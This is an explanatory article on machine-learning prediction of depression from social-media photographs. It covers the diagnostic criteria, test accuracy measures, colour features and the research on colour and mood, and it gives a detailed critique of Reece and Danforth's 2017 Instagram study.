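# Predicting depression from social-media photographs, and how it compares with doctors' unaided diagnosis

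## What depression is, and how a test for it is scored

Depression is a common mental disorder that doctors usually diagnose by talking with the patient. In 2017 Reece and Danforth reported, in *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, that a computer model could detect depression from people's Instagram photographs and outperformed general practitioners (family doctors) working without a questionnaire. Whether the model outperformed the doctors depends on who counts as depressed and how right and wrong answers are scored.

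### What a diagnosis requires

Most research defines depression using the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. Under the fifth edition, as summarised by NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, a person must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks. At least one must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure, present most of the day and nearly every day. The other seven are a marked change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowing that other people can observe, fatigue, a sense of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble thinking or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, has a similar list and the same two-week minimum.

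For a diagnosis of depression, the symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important part of living. UpToDate's *DSM 5 TR criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) also requires that neither a substance nor another medical condition explain the episode. Bereavement, financial ruin or serious illness can bring intense sadness without depression, so the criteria include a note on loss, and someone has to judge whether a person's response to it is depression.

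Doctors cannot make that judgement from a blood test or scan. *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (Nautilus, 2026), by a former member of the committee planning the next DSM, states that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker (a measurable biological sign), apart from the proteins that help to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. This is partly because depression is a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that may have several causes. The five-of-nine rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom, so it seems unlikely that a single biological sign would fit every case.

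In *A systematic evaluation of machine learning–based biomarkers for major depressive disorder* (2024), which covered 1,801 depressed and healthy people, the best program classified brain scans correctly only 62% of the time. C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation in the blood, is one of the more promising leads, but only about a quarter of depressed patients have raised levels, according to KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists' Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window*. Infections and injuries also raise it. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a process for bringing biological findings into later editions of the DSM. According to KFF Health News, the association's committee emphasised in its paper that such markers are not ready for widespread use.

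### Ways of establishing it, from strongest to weakest

To score a test or a doctor's diagnoses, researchers compare them with another measure that they agree to treat as the truth, called the reference standard. Errors in the reference standard cause errors in the score. For example, if it misses a depressed person whom the test identifies, the researchers will record a false alarm.

**Structured diagnostic interviews** make the best reference standard. Until the 1980s, researchers relied almost entirely on unstructured conversations between clinician and patient. Levis, Yan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses* that the poor reliability of these conversations led researchers to develop interviews that follow the diagnostic criteria step by step. In semi-structured interviews, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID),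 a trained clinician asks set questions, adds others where an answer is unclear, and decides whether each symptom is present. Fully structured interviews, such as the Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI), are complete scripts that a lay interviewer can read out. A script makes interviewers more consistent, but it doesn't let them ask follow-up questions, such as whether a new baby explains a patient's lost sleep.

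These interviews differ in how readily they classify someone as depressed. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is very short, and its designers meant it to classify too many people as depressed rather than too few. Levis, McMillan and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability*, pooled 46 studies of women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Among women with similar symptom scores, the odds of being classified as depressed were 3.7 times as high with the MINI as with the CIDI. Only three of the studies used the CIDI, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 11.4, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But an earlier analysis of 57 studies found a difference in the same direction, with the MINI classifying people as depressed about twice as often.

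Doctors can also diagnose depression using **their own judgement**, without a questionnaire, scale or structured interview. This is called an unaided diagnosis. The doctor can ask how long the symptoms have lasted, look for another illness and weigh the effect on the patient's life. NICE tells clinicians to make that kind of assessment instead of relying on a symptom count. But there is no fixed procedure, so two doctors may ask the same patient different things. Researchers who validate questionnaires generally want a stricter method of diagnosis. *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9*, a systematic review, included studies that had used a standardised structured interview to make the diagnosis.

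**Self-report questionnaires** are scored lists of symptoms that people fill in themselves. The nine items of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) follow the nine DSM symptoms. Each is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27, and researchers usually treat 10 or more as a positive result. The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D) has 20 items and came out of survey research. The Beck Depression Inventory is another widely used questionnaire. All of them are popular because they are cheap and quick. But Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* that a score cannot distinguish symptoms of major depression from the same symptoms with another medical or psychological cause, and does not account for impairment.

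Clinicians rank above questionnaires here because of what they can take into account. This ranking does not mean that a hurried doctor agrees with a structured interview more often than a good questionnaire does, which would have to be measured.

**A person's statement that they were once diagnosed** is the weakest evidence. Researchers who work with public posts often have nothing better, so they treat a sentence such as "I was diagnosed with depression" as a proxy label, a stand-in for the diagnosis. *Enabling Early Health Care Intervention by Detecting Depression*, a study of web forums, notes that researchers in earlier work of this type could not be certain that users had ever been formally diagnosed, and had to infer the date of a past diagnosis from vague expressions of time.

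The date of a diagnosis matters because depression comes and goes. A diagnostic interview for current depression covers the last two weeks. According to *Identification of diagnostic markers for major depressive disorder*, with timely treatment an episode lasts roughly three to six months and most patients recover within a year, although longer episodes have a worse outlook and a greater chance of recurrence. So a person with a history of depression may have been well for years. Reece and Danforth acknowledged that a diagnosis does not mean someone is in a depressive state at every moment. A model that separates people who have ever been diagnosed from people who never have may be detecting something lasting about them, whereas a doctor has to judge whether a patient is depressed now.

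Screening also differs from diagnosis. A screening test cheaply sorts a large group into people who need a closer look and people who probably don't. Under the NICE guideline, a patient who answers yes to either of two short identification questions goes on to a mental health assessment, and a diagnosis is made only after that. A positive PHQ-9 is likewise a reason for further assessment, not a diagnosis.

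### Counting right and wrong answers

Once researchers have a reference standard, they can sort everyone they test into four groups. True positives (TP) are depressed people whom the test labels depressed, and false negatives (FN) are depressed people it misses. True negatives (TN) are people without depression whom the test labels not depressed, and false positives (FP) are people without depression whom it labels depressed. The usual measures are ratios of these counts or combinations of those ratios.

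| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of depressed people whom the test finds |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of people without depression whom the test clears |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of people labelled depressed who are depressed |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | Share of people cleared who are not depressed |
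| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Youden's index | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0 for a useless test, 1 for a perfect one |

Sensitivity is calculated only from depressed people and specificity only from the rest, so neither changes merely because a sample contains more of one group. The predictive values use both groups, so they depend on the base rate, the share of the sample that is depressed.

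Suppose a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is given to two groups of 1,000 people, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second are depressed.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed / not depressed | 500 / 500 | 100 / 900 |
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
| False negatives | 100 | 20 |
| False positives | 50 | 90 |
| True negatives | 450 | 810 |
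| Positive predictive value | 89% | 47% |
| Negative predictive value | 82% | 98% |
| Share of all answers correct | 85% | 89% |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Youden's index | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The test is exactly the same in both columns. In the first, a person whom it labels depressed very probably is. In the second, that person is slightly more likely not to be, because a 10% error rate among 900 people produces 90 false alarms and there were only 100 depressed people to find. With *p* for the base rate, the general formula is:

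positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

At a base rate of 10% this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%.

The denominator of that fraction is the share of people whom the test labels depressed, which here is 17%, although only 10% are depressed. Surveys that count high questionnaire scores as cases of depression overestimate how common it is for the same reason. Levis and colleagues calculate in their review of prevalence estimates that if 5% of a population has depression, about 16% will score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The negative predictive value rises as the base rate falls, so at low base rates it is high even for a mediocre test. This is consistent with the conclusion of Mitchell, Yadegarfar and colleagues (2018) in *Case finding and screening clinical utility of the Patient Health Questionnaire*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies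 in primary care, that the questionnaire is useful for ruling depression out but cannot confirm it.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure of a test. In the example, it rose from 85% to 89% while the positive predictive value nearly halved. At the 10% base rate, labeling everyone as not depressed would give an even higher accuracy, 90%, but would identify none of the people with depression.

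The F1 score avoids that problem, since such a rule has a recall of zero. But at a base rate of 50%, a rule that labels everybody depressed has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. That is higher than the invented test's 0.59 at a base rate of 10%, although the rule uses no information about anyone. **F1 scores from samples with different base rates are not comparable**, and neither are precision figures. Youden's index is zero for this rule at any base rate, but it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which may not be appropriate when a missed case is much more or less serious than a false alarm.

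### Cut-offs and the ROC curve

Most tests produce a score, and a person counts as positive if their score is above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more depressed people but also produces more false alarms. In the figures that Köse and colleagues drew from a meta-analysis of the PHQ-9, average sensitivity is 94% and specificity 54% at a cut-off of 5, compared with 52% and 94% at a cut-off of 15.

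A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every cut-off. Guessing gives a diagonal line. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen person without depression, with ties counting as half, so it does not depend on the base rate. The AUC does not measure how well the test performs at the particular cut-off used in practice. A doctor's yes-or-no diagnoses give only one point on the graph, so the natural comparison is with the model's sensitivity and specificity at a stated cut-off. Youden's index is the height of such a point above the diagonal.

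Sensitivity and specificity don't depend mathematically on the base rate, but they can still vary with the kind of people tested. When Köse and colleagues applied published PHQ-9 accuracy figures to a large American health survey, fewer people tested positive than those figures implied, and they estimated that specificity was higher in the general population than in the diagnostic studies. Accuracy can also be lower outside a study. It is easy to separate people with marked depression from volunteers with no history of it, and a test that can do this may be less accurate among general practice patients, many of whom are tired, grieving, anxious or physically ill.

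## How a photograph becomes data, and the laboratory studies of colour and mood

A program that predicts depression from photographs first turns each photograph into a list of measurements, called features. A statistical model then combines the features of many photographs into a score. Researchers can apply a cut-off to this score, as they would with a questionnaire. Reece and Danforth measured colour partly because of laboratory research on colour and mood, but that research supports their choice less well than their paper suggests.

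### From pixels to hue, saturation and value

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel is usually stored as three numbers from 0 to 255, giving the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB). Screens use these numbers, but they are awkward for psychology because darkening a picture changes all three. Researchers therefore convert them to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is the type of colour, expressed as an angle on a wheel with red at 0°, yellow at 60° and blue at 240°. Saturation is vividness, from 0 for grey to 1 for a pure colour, and value is brightness, from 0 for black to 1.

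Take a muted blue pixel with red at 60, green at 90 and blue at 120. The largest of the three numbers is 120 and the smallest is 60, so:

- value = largest / 255 = 120 / 255 = 0.47
- saturation = (largest − smallest) / largest = 60 / 120 = 0.50
- hue, when blue is largest = 60° × (4 + (red − green) / (largest − smallest)) = 60° × (4 − 0.5) = 210°

The table compares this pixel with three others that each differ from it in only one property.

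| Red, green, blue | Hue | Saturation | Value | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 120 | 210° | 0.50 | 0.47 | Muted blue |
| 90, 105, 120 | 210° | 0.25 | 0.47 | Greyer |
| 30, 45, 60 | 210° | 0.50 | 0.24 | Darker |
| 120, 90, 60 | 30° | 0.50 | 0.47 | Brown |

Reece and Danforth averaged each property over all the pixels in a photograph. This loses a lot of information, since a picture that is half black and half white has the same average brightness as a plain grey one. Averaging hue can also give the wrong colour, because hue is an angle. Hues of 350° and 10° are both reds, but their ordinary average is 180°, which is blue-green. Averaging the angles as directions on the colour wheel avoids this.

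Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019), in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, used a longer list of colour features. They classed an image as greyscale if it had no pixel with a saturation above 0.2 and a value between 0.15 and 0.95, since hue is unreliable outside those limits. To count an image's distinct hues, they divided the colour wheel into 20 equal bins and counted each bin with at least 5% as many pixels as the fullest one. Professional photographs usually have a low count. They also based their predictions on the standard deviations of hue, saturation and value, which capture some of the variation that an average loses.

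Two of their other features come from an experiment on how people respond emotionally to colours:

pleasure = 0.69 × value + 0.22 × saturation

arousal = −0.31 × value + 0.60 × saturation

The muted blue pixel scores 0.43 for pleasure and 0.15 for arousal. These scores do not measure what the photographer felt. The published results for pleasure are also inconsistent with the formula. Guntuku and colleagues report that Twitter users with higher depression scores posted images with lower brightness and saturation but slightly higher pleasure. Both weights in the pleasure formula are positive, so pleasure must fall when brightness and saturation both fall. Unless the three results come from different sets of images, either the formula or the figures contain an error.

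### Faces, objects and learned features

Colour averages don't show what a photograph depicts. Researchers count the people in it with face-detection software, which marks each region of the image that looks like a face. Reece and Danforth used the number of faces as a measure of social activity, though a very rough one, since a selfie taken at a crowded party may contain one face. For profile pictures, Guntuku and colleagues also used commercial software to estimate how much of the picture the face filled, which way it was turned, whether the person was smiling, and how strongly the face expressed emotions such as joy, anger and sadness.

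Other software identifies objects and scenes. Guntuku and colleagues used a commercial tagging service to get the ten most likely tags for each image, then discarded the rare ones, leaving 1,299 tags. Many of these nearly always appeared together, such as "glass", "drink" and "beverage", so the researchers grouped them into 400 clusters and recorded how often each cluster appeared in a user's pictures. They also used a neural network that scores photographs for qualities such as colour harmony, lighting, symmetry and the rule of thirds, and gives an overall aesthetic score. The network learned from images people had rated, so a low score means a photograph resembles ones those raters disliked.

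In all these methods a person decides in advance what to measure, but a neural network can supply features that nobody chose. Guntuku and colleagues ran each image through VGG-Net, a 19-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and took the 4,096 numbers from the layer just before the output. These numbers can capture texture and layout that a list of tags would miss, but most of them have no simple meaning. With so many features, a model trained on a few hundred people can also easily fit a pattern that holds only for those people.

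It is also hard to know what such a model has detected, because depression is more common in some groups than others, and it can do better than chance just by identifying a person's group. In Guntuku and colleagues' study, software estimates of age, gender and race from profile pictures predicted depression scores better than facial expressions did.

Khoo, Lim and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 studies in *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* and found that neural networks have become steadily more popular in this field. The newest kind is the vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text and produces text. It converts the image into a sequence of number lists, which it processes together with the words of the request. Researchers can ask it to describe the photograph and use the description as a feature, or ask it whether the photographer seems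 depressed. The answer may change with the wording of the question, so the wording is part of the test.

### Pooling photographs and producing a label

Researchers can learn little about a person from one photograph, so they combine many. Guntuku and colleagues averaged each feature over all of a user's images and left out users who had posted fewer than 20. Reece and Danforth averaged over each day a person posted and called the result a user-day.

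Suppose someone posts three photographs on Monday, with average saturations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and one on Tuesday, with an average saturation of 0.2. Pooling by day gives two observations, 0.40 and 0.20. Pooling by person gives a single observation, 0.35, which is closer to Monday's figure because Monday has more photographs.

Reece and Danforth analysed each person's photographs by day because depression comes and goes, which made a whole posting history too coarse a unit. But they had no daily measure of mood. They gave each day's posts the same label as the person who posted them, so a cheerful day years before an illness could count as a depressed observation. Guntuku and colleagues criticised the study for this, since it had measured depression only once, by questionnaire.

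Pooling by day also produces many similar observations from each person. Someone may always photograph the same dim kitchen, or use the same phone. If some of that person's days are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can score well by recognising the kitchen. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training data and inflates the measured accuracy. Guntuku and colleagues prevented this by putting all of a user's images in either the training data or the test data.

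A model then turns the pooled features into a prediction. Reece and Danforth's best-performing model was a random forest of 100 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. For example, the first question might be whether average saturation is below 0.30 and the next whether the photographs contain fewer than 0.5 faces on average, with two yeses leading to the label "depressed". The program builds the tree from labelled observations, choosing at each step the question that best separates the two groups.

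A single tree tends to fit accidents in its training data. A random forest contains many trees, each built from a different random sample of the observations, and each question in a tree can use only a random selection of the features. The trees therefore make somewhat different mistakes, many of which cancel out when their results are combined. If 63 of 100 trees classify an observation as "depressed", the score is 0.63, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the forest returns that label. In Reece and Danforth's study, the label applied to a user-day. To classify a person, someone would still have to decide how many "depressed" days are enough.

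A random forest can detect combinations of features, such as darkness mattering only in photographs without faces. But it is hard to tell from 100 trees whether darker photographs point towards depression, so Reece and Danforth fitted a separate logistic regression to find the direction of each feature's effect.

### Which colours depressed people choose

*The Manchester Color Wheel* (Carruthers, Morris and colleagues, 2010) found that depressed people choose grey to describe their mood. It did not find that they prefer darker, greyer colours, although Reece and Danforth cite it for that claim.

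The wheel is a printed chart of 38 colours: four shades each of red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown, four greys, black and white. Carruthers and colleagues showed it to 105 healthy, 108 anxious and 110 depressed people, whom they had sorted using a self-report questionnaire. They asked everyone which colour they felt most drawn to, which was their favourite, and whether they associated their mood over recent months with a colour.

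The groups differed greatly in how they linked colour to mood. Only 39% of the healthy volunteers associated their mood with any colour, compared with 79% of the depressed group. Among those who made an association, healthy people most often chose a yellow, while 32 of the 87 depressed people chose one of two greys. By one of the study's definitions, 72% of these depressed people chose a negative colour, meaning one that a separate group of healthy volunteers had tended to link with low mood. The figure for healthy people was 17%.

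The groups did not differ in their favourite colours or in the colours they felt drawn to. A yellow attracted the most people in every group, and the most popular favourites were blues. Only two people in the study named white or a grey as their favourite. So the experiment gives no reason to expect bluer photographs from depressed people in particular. It does not rule out a small difference in taste, because the answers were unstable. When 59 healthy volunteers repeated the test two weeks later, only 46% named the same favourite.

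Reece and Danforth also cite Barrick, Taylor and Correa's *Color sensitivity and mood disorders* (2002). By their account, it found that people who identified themselves as depressed were more likely to perceive their surroundings as grey or lacking in colour. Khoo and colleagues describe the same correlation in almost the same words but credit it to a later social-media study, so this is probably a single finding. Self-reports cannot settle the question in the 2002 paper's subtitle, "biology or metaphor?", because a person who agrees that the world looks grey may be describing what they see or how they feel about their life.

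### Contrast in the retina

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by recording from the eye. In a pattern electroretinogram, an electrode touching the eye picks up the retina's electrical response while black and white squares on a screen swap places several times a second. The response grows as the contrast between the squares increases, and the rate of that growth is called the contrast gain.

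In *Seeing gray when feeling blue?* (2010), Bubl and colleagues measured contrast gain in 40 patients with major depression, half of them on medication, and 40 matched healthy people. It was about 50% lower in the patients, and lowest in those with the most severe depression. Contrast gain correctly classified 31 of the patients (a sensitivity of 77.5%) and 37 of the healthy people (a specificity of 92.5%). These figures are impressive, although telling patients from healthy volunteers is the easy case.

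Later results are mixed. The same group found that contrast gain returned to normal in patients who recovered, but only ten of the 14 patients recovered. In 2013 Fam and colleagues found normal contrast gain in 20 patients. Theirs is the only study by another team among the earlier ones listed in *Replication of Reduced Pattern Electroretinogram Amplitudes in Depression With Improved Recording Parameters* (Friedel, Tebartz van Elst and colleagues, 2021). That replication, which shares several authors with the 2010 paper, found weaker retinal responses in 12 patients than in 12 healthy people. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant only for the smallest squares.

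A later, larger study by Friedel, Tebartz van Elst and colleagues (2024), *Reduced contrast sensitivity, pattern electroretinogram ratio, and diminished a-wave amplitude*, compared 30 patients with 42 healthy people. The raw responses did not differ significantly between the groups. The ratio of the response to small squares to the response to very large ones was 11.3% lower in the patients, but unrelated to symptom severity. Compared with healthy people, the ratio was 15% lower in the 21 patients on medication and 6.7% higher in the nine who took none. The unmedicated group was small and about 12 years younger, but the pattern could mean that the drugs contributed to the result.

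The evidence on what patients can see is more consistent. In the 2024 study, patients needed about 1.5 times as much contrast as healthy people to tell which way the gap in a ring was facing. Fam and colleagues also found reduced contrast sensitivity, although the retinal recordings were normal. Poor concentration, a symptom of depression, may explain some of the reduced sensitivity.

These experiments used black, white and grey patterns, so they did not test colour vision. Direct tests of it are rarer. In one small study, depressed patients were worse than healthy people at telling similar hues apart.

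### The retracted paper on sadness and colour

Thorstenson, Pazda and Elliot published the best-known study of sadness and colour vision in *Psychological Science* in 2015, but later withdrew it. Students watched a film clip and then identified faint patches as red, yellow, green or blue. In the first experiment, some saw a sad scene from *The Lion King* and others a comedy routine. In the second, a neutral film of sticks replaced the comedy. The researchers concluded that sadness made people worse at seeing blues and yellows but not reds and greens.

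The claim depended on the difference between the two pairs of colours, because sad people might have done worse simply by making less effort. But the researchers had not tested whether the effect was larger for blue and yellow than for red and green. In *Does sadness impair color perception?*, Holcombe, Brown and colleagues (2016) ran that test on the published data and found no significant difference in either experiment (p = 0.06 and p = 0.52).

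The second experiment's data were also very strange. Of its 130 participants, 53 scored exactly 50% on the blue and yellow patches, and 49 of these got every blue patch right and every yellow patch wrong. Someone guessing among four colours would have got about three of the 12 yellow patches right. The pattern occurred in both the sad and neutral groups, and Holcombe and colleagues could not explain it.

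The journal's notice, *Retraction of "Sadness Impairs Color Perception"*, states that the authors requested the withdrawal. They had acknowledged the missing comparison and the odd scores. KPBS (2015) reported that the editor attributed the retraction entirely to honest mistakes, and that the authors remained confident in their idea and planned to repeat the work. Holcombe and colleagues argued that repeating the second experiment with minor changes would not be enough, because the clips differed in colour as well as mood, and looking at a film's colours can alter how the next colours appear. Reece and Danforth did not cite the paper, so its retraction does not affect their argument.

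### From a colour chart to a published photograph

Even if studies firmly established that depressed people see less colour, it would not follow that they post greyer photographs. A camera records the light that reaches it, however the photographer perceives the scene. If the world looks washed out to someone, an accurate photograph of it will too, so they have no reason to make it greyer. They might even increase the colour to compensate.

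A colour preference would be more relevant, but choosing a colour from a chart is very different from choosing a photograph to publish. People photograph a friend or a meal for the subject itself, and the colours come with it. The lighting, the season and the phone's automatic settings alter those colours, and the person then decides which pictures to edit and which to share. The Manchester experiment did not measure any of these influences.

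Its result on mood does suggest one possible route. If people sometimes post pictures to express how they feel, depressed people may choose grey ones for the same reason that they chose grey on the wheel. If so, a model would be detecting a deliberate message and would tend to miss people who hide their low mood. Depression could also change photographs in ways that don't involve colour. People who stay at home more will take more of their pictures indoors, where there is less light, and a program that measures brightness cannot distinguish these pictures from ones chosen because they are dark.

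## The 2017 Instagram study

Reece and Danforth (2016) posted the first version of their study online in August 2016, and *EPJ Data Science* published the final article a year later. Both versions give the same results, but several of the study's weaknesses are easiest to see in the first version's long appendix, which lists each group's averages and describes the testing. The main model labelled about 60% of user-days correctly. That is better than chance, but the test was probably too easy, because the same people's photographs seem to have appeared in both the training and the test data.

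### Recruiting the participants

Reece and Danforth recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between February and April 2016 they ran one survey for people with a diagnosis of depression and another for a control group with no history of it. They accepted only workers with American internet addresses who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks and had an approval rating of 95% or more. Of the 509 people who began a survey, 221 refused to share their Instagram data. Another 84 depressed people and 95 controls finished the survey and shared their data. The other 109 presumably failed an entry requirement or gave up partway.

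The depressed participants gave the date of their first diagnosis, or a rough date if they couldn't remember, and filled in the CES-D questionnaire. Reece and Danforth kept only those who scored 22 or more, which reduced the group from 84 to 71. In the published article, they mistakenly wrote that they had excluded people who scored 22 or higher, which would have removed the most depressed participants. Reece and Danforth (2017) issued an erratum a month later that changed the wording to "21 or lower", as in the 2016 version. The mistake was only in the wording and did not affect the results.

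A "depressed" participant was therefore someone who reported a past diagnosis and also had a high questionnaire score in early 2016. No clinician interviewed anyone for the study. The controls only had to report that they had never been diagnosed. Their survey questions, listed in the appendix, do not include the CES-D, so a control with undiagnosed depression would have counted as healthy. That would make the two groups harder to distinguish. Dropping the 13 people with a past diagnosis but a low current score probably made the groups easier to distinguish, since those people were the least clear-cut cases.

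The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to depression. Their average ages were close, at 28.8 for the depressed group and 30.7 for the controls. But Reece and Danforth recorded gender only for the controls, 65% of whom were women. If the depressed group had a different share of women, a model could have gained some accuracy by detecting gender, and the published figures can't be used to correct for that. The control survey also recruited for three other studies, so it asked about pregnancy, cancer and post-traumatic stress disorder. The appendix doesn't make clear whether answering yes to any of these excluded someone from the control group. If past pregnancy did, the controls would have included fewer parents and presumably posted fewer photographs of children.

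### From 43,950 photographs to two datasets

The 166 participants had posted 43,950 photographs. For each one, Reece and Danforth measured average hue, saturation and brightness, counted any faces, and checked whether the user had applied one of Instagram's filters. They also recorded likes, comments and the number of photographs the person posted that day, none of which come from the image itself. The number of likes, for example, depends heavily on how many followers the person has. The article has no results for a model that used only the pixels, so its accuracy figures are for the image and non-image data combined.

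Pooling the photographs by day gave 24,713 user-days, of which 13,230 (53.5%) came from depressed participants. Only 43% of the people were depressed, but they posted a median of 196 photographs each, compared with 100 for the controls. A few very active users pulled the mean across both groups up to 265 photographs a person, far above the median of 122.5. In an analysis by day, someone who posted on 500 days counts 50 times as much as someone who posted on ten.

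Reece and Danforth built a second dataset that included only the photographs depressed participants had posted before their first diagnosis, along with all of the controls' photographs. They were concerned that, after a diagnosis, people may come to see depression as part of who they are and choose pictures that convey it. A model trained on those pictures might detect that deliberate self-portrayal and miss depressed people who had not yet seen a doctor. The second dataset had 18,513 user-days, 7,030 of them (38%) from depressed participants. Reece and Danforth called the models trained on the first and second datasets "All-data" and "Pre-diagnosis", respectively.

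Both models were random forests. Reece and Danforth trained each on 70% of the user-days and tested it on the remaining 30%. They did this with five random splits and averaged the results. The number of decision trees is 100 in the article but 1,200 in the 2016 version. One of these numbers is probably a misprint, since the results in the two versions are identical to three decimal places.

### What the models got right and wrong

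The table compares each model with a rule that ignores the photographs and labels every day depressed. The models' first five figures come from *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*. The rest follow from those figures and the base rates.

| Measure | All-data model | Every day "depressed" | Pre-diagnosis model | Every day "depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 0.697 | 1 | 0.318 | 1 |
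| Specificity | 0.478 | 0 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 0.604 | 0.535 | 0.541 | 0.380 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.579 | none cleared | 0.665 | none cleared |
| F1 score | 0.647 | 0.697 | 0.401 | 0.551 |
| Youden's index | 0.175 | 0 | 0.151 | 0 |
| Share of all answers correct | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

Out of every 100 user-days, the All-data model correctly labelled 37 as depressed, missed 17, raised 23 false alarms and correctly cleared 23. It was therefore correct on 60 of the 100, and it labelled slightly more than half of the controls' days as depressed. The 70% figure in news coverage is the model's recall, the share of depressed users' days that it caught. Thompson (2017), in *Instagram photos may offer snapshot of mental health*, reported it as the rate at which the program assessed users accurately, which is a different and more impressive claim.

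The Pre-diagnosis model labelled far fewer days as depressed, only about 22%, and missed more than two thirds of depressed people's days. It was right for 64% of days, but labelling every day "not depressed" would have been right for 62%.

**Both models have a lower F1 score than the rule that labels everything depressed.** For the All-data model, the rule has a precision of 0.535 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.535 / 1.535, or about 0.70. The model's F1 score is 0.647. Reece and Danforth didn't report this baseline. In a footnote, they say they found it more meaningful to compare the models with general practitioners than with a naive rule that always picks the larger class. The larger class in the full dataset is "depressed", so that naive rule is the one in the table.

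Measured by Youden's index, both models still did better than a rule that ignores the photographs, which would score zero. The F1 score leaves out true negatives, so it favours a rule that labels every day depressed. Precision is a fairer comparison here. When the All-data model labelled a day depressed, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 53.5% for days picked at random. For the Pre-diagnosis model the figures are 54% and 38%, a larger improvement, though on far fewer days.

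All of these figures are for user-days. Reece and Danforth acknowledge in another footnote that, for clarity, they sometimes write "participants" when they mean user-days. News coverage also described the results as being about people. According to Central Florida Public Media's *Instagramming In Black And White?* (2016), the program worked out which users had depression, but the study has no such result.

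### How much bluer, greyer and darker

Reece and Danforth concluded that depressed people's photographs were bluer, greyer and darker. The averages in the appendix show how large the differences were. The last column of this table gives each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely user-days vary. Researchers conventionally call a standardised difference of 0.2 small.

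| Feature, averaged over user-days | Depressed | Controls | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (0 to 1) | 0.345 | 0.338 | 0.04 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.338 | 0.347 | −0.06 |
| Brightness (0 to 1) | 0.535 | 0.547 | −0.08 |
| Photographs posted that day | 1.875 | 1.667 | 0.11 |
| Photographs with a detected face | 0.769 | 0.615 | 0.15 |
| Likes | 16.2 | 18.9 | −0.08 |
| Comments | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

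The differences in hue, saturation and brightness are all less than half the size that counts as small. The largest, in brightness, is about three steps on the 0-to-255 scale that screens use, which nobody would notice. If brightness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen day from a depressed participant would be darker than one from a control about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For hue and saturation, the figures are between 51% and 52%.

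The regression that Reece and Danforth used to find the direction of each feature's association with depression gives similar results. A one-standard-deviation increase in hue raises the odds that a day's photographs came from a depressed person by about 5%. A one-standard-deviation decrease raises the odds by about 8% for brightness and about 10% for saturation.

A higher average hue also does not necessarily mean that photographs are "bluer". Reds lie at both ends of the hue scale, so more purplish reds, with values close to 1, would raise the average just as more blue would. Both groups averaged about 0.34, which corresponds to green, probably because their photographs mix warm colours near the bottom of the scale with blues higher up.

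Reece and Danforth report a 99% probability that each feature in the All-data model had a real effect, even though the differences were small. But their regression treated the 24,713 user-days as independent, when they came from only 166 people. Days from the same person resemble one another, so the hundredth day adds much less information than the first. If the colours of any two days from one person had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented but modest figure), the standard error of each colour difference would be about four times as large as the one that assumes independence, even if everyone had posted on the same number of days. None of the three colour differences would then be significant at the usual 5% level.

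The findings on filters have the same weakness. Depressed participants used filters less than controls did. When they used one, they disproportionately chose Inkwell, which turns a photograph black and white, while controls disproportionately chose Valencia, which lightens it. The reported p-value has 163 zeros after the decimal point, but people tend to stick to a favourite filter, so one depressed participant with several hundred Inkwell photographs could have produced much of the difference.

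### Before and after diagnosis

The appendix gives separate averages for depressed participants' user-days before diagnosis. By subtracting these from the totals, it is possible to work out the averages for the remaining 6,200 days. For hue, the calculation is:

(13,230 × 0.345 − 7,030 × 0.360) / 6,200 = 0.328

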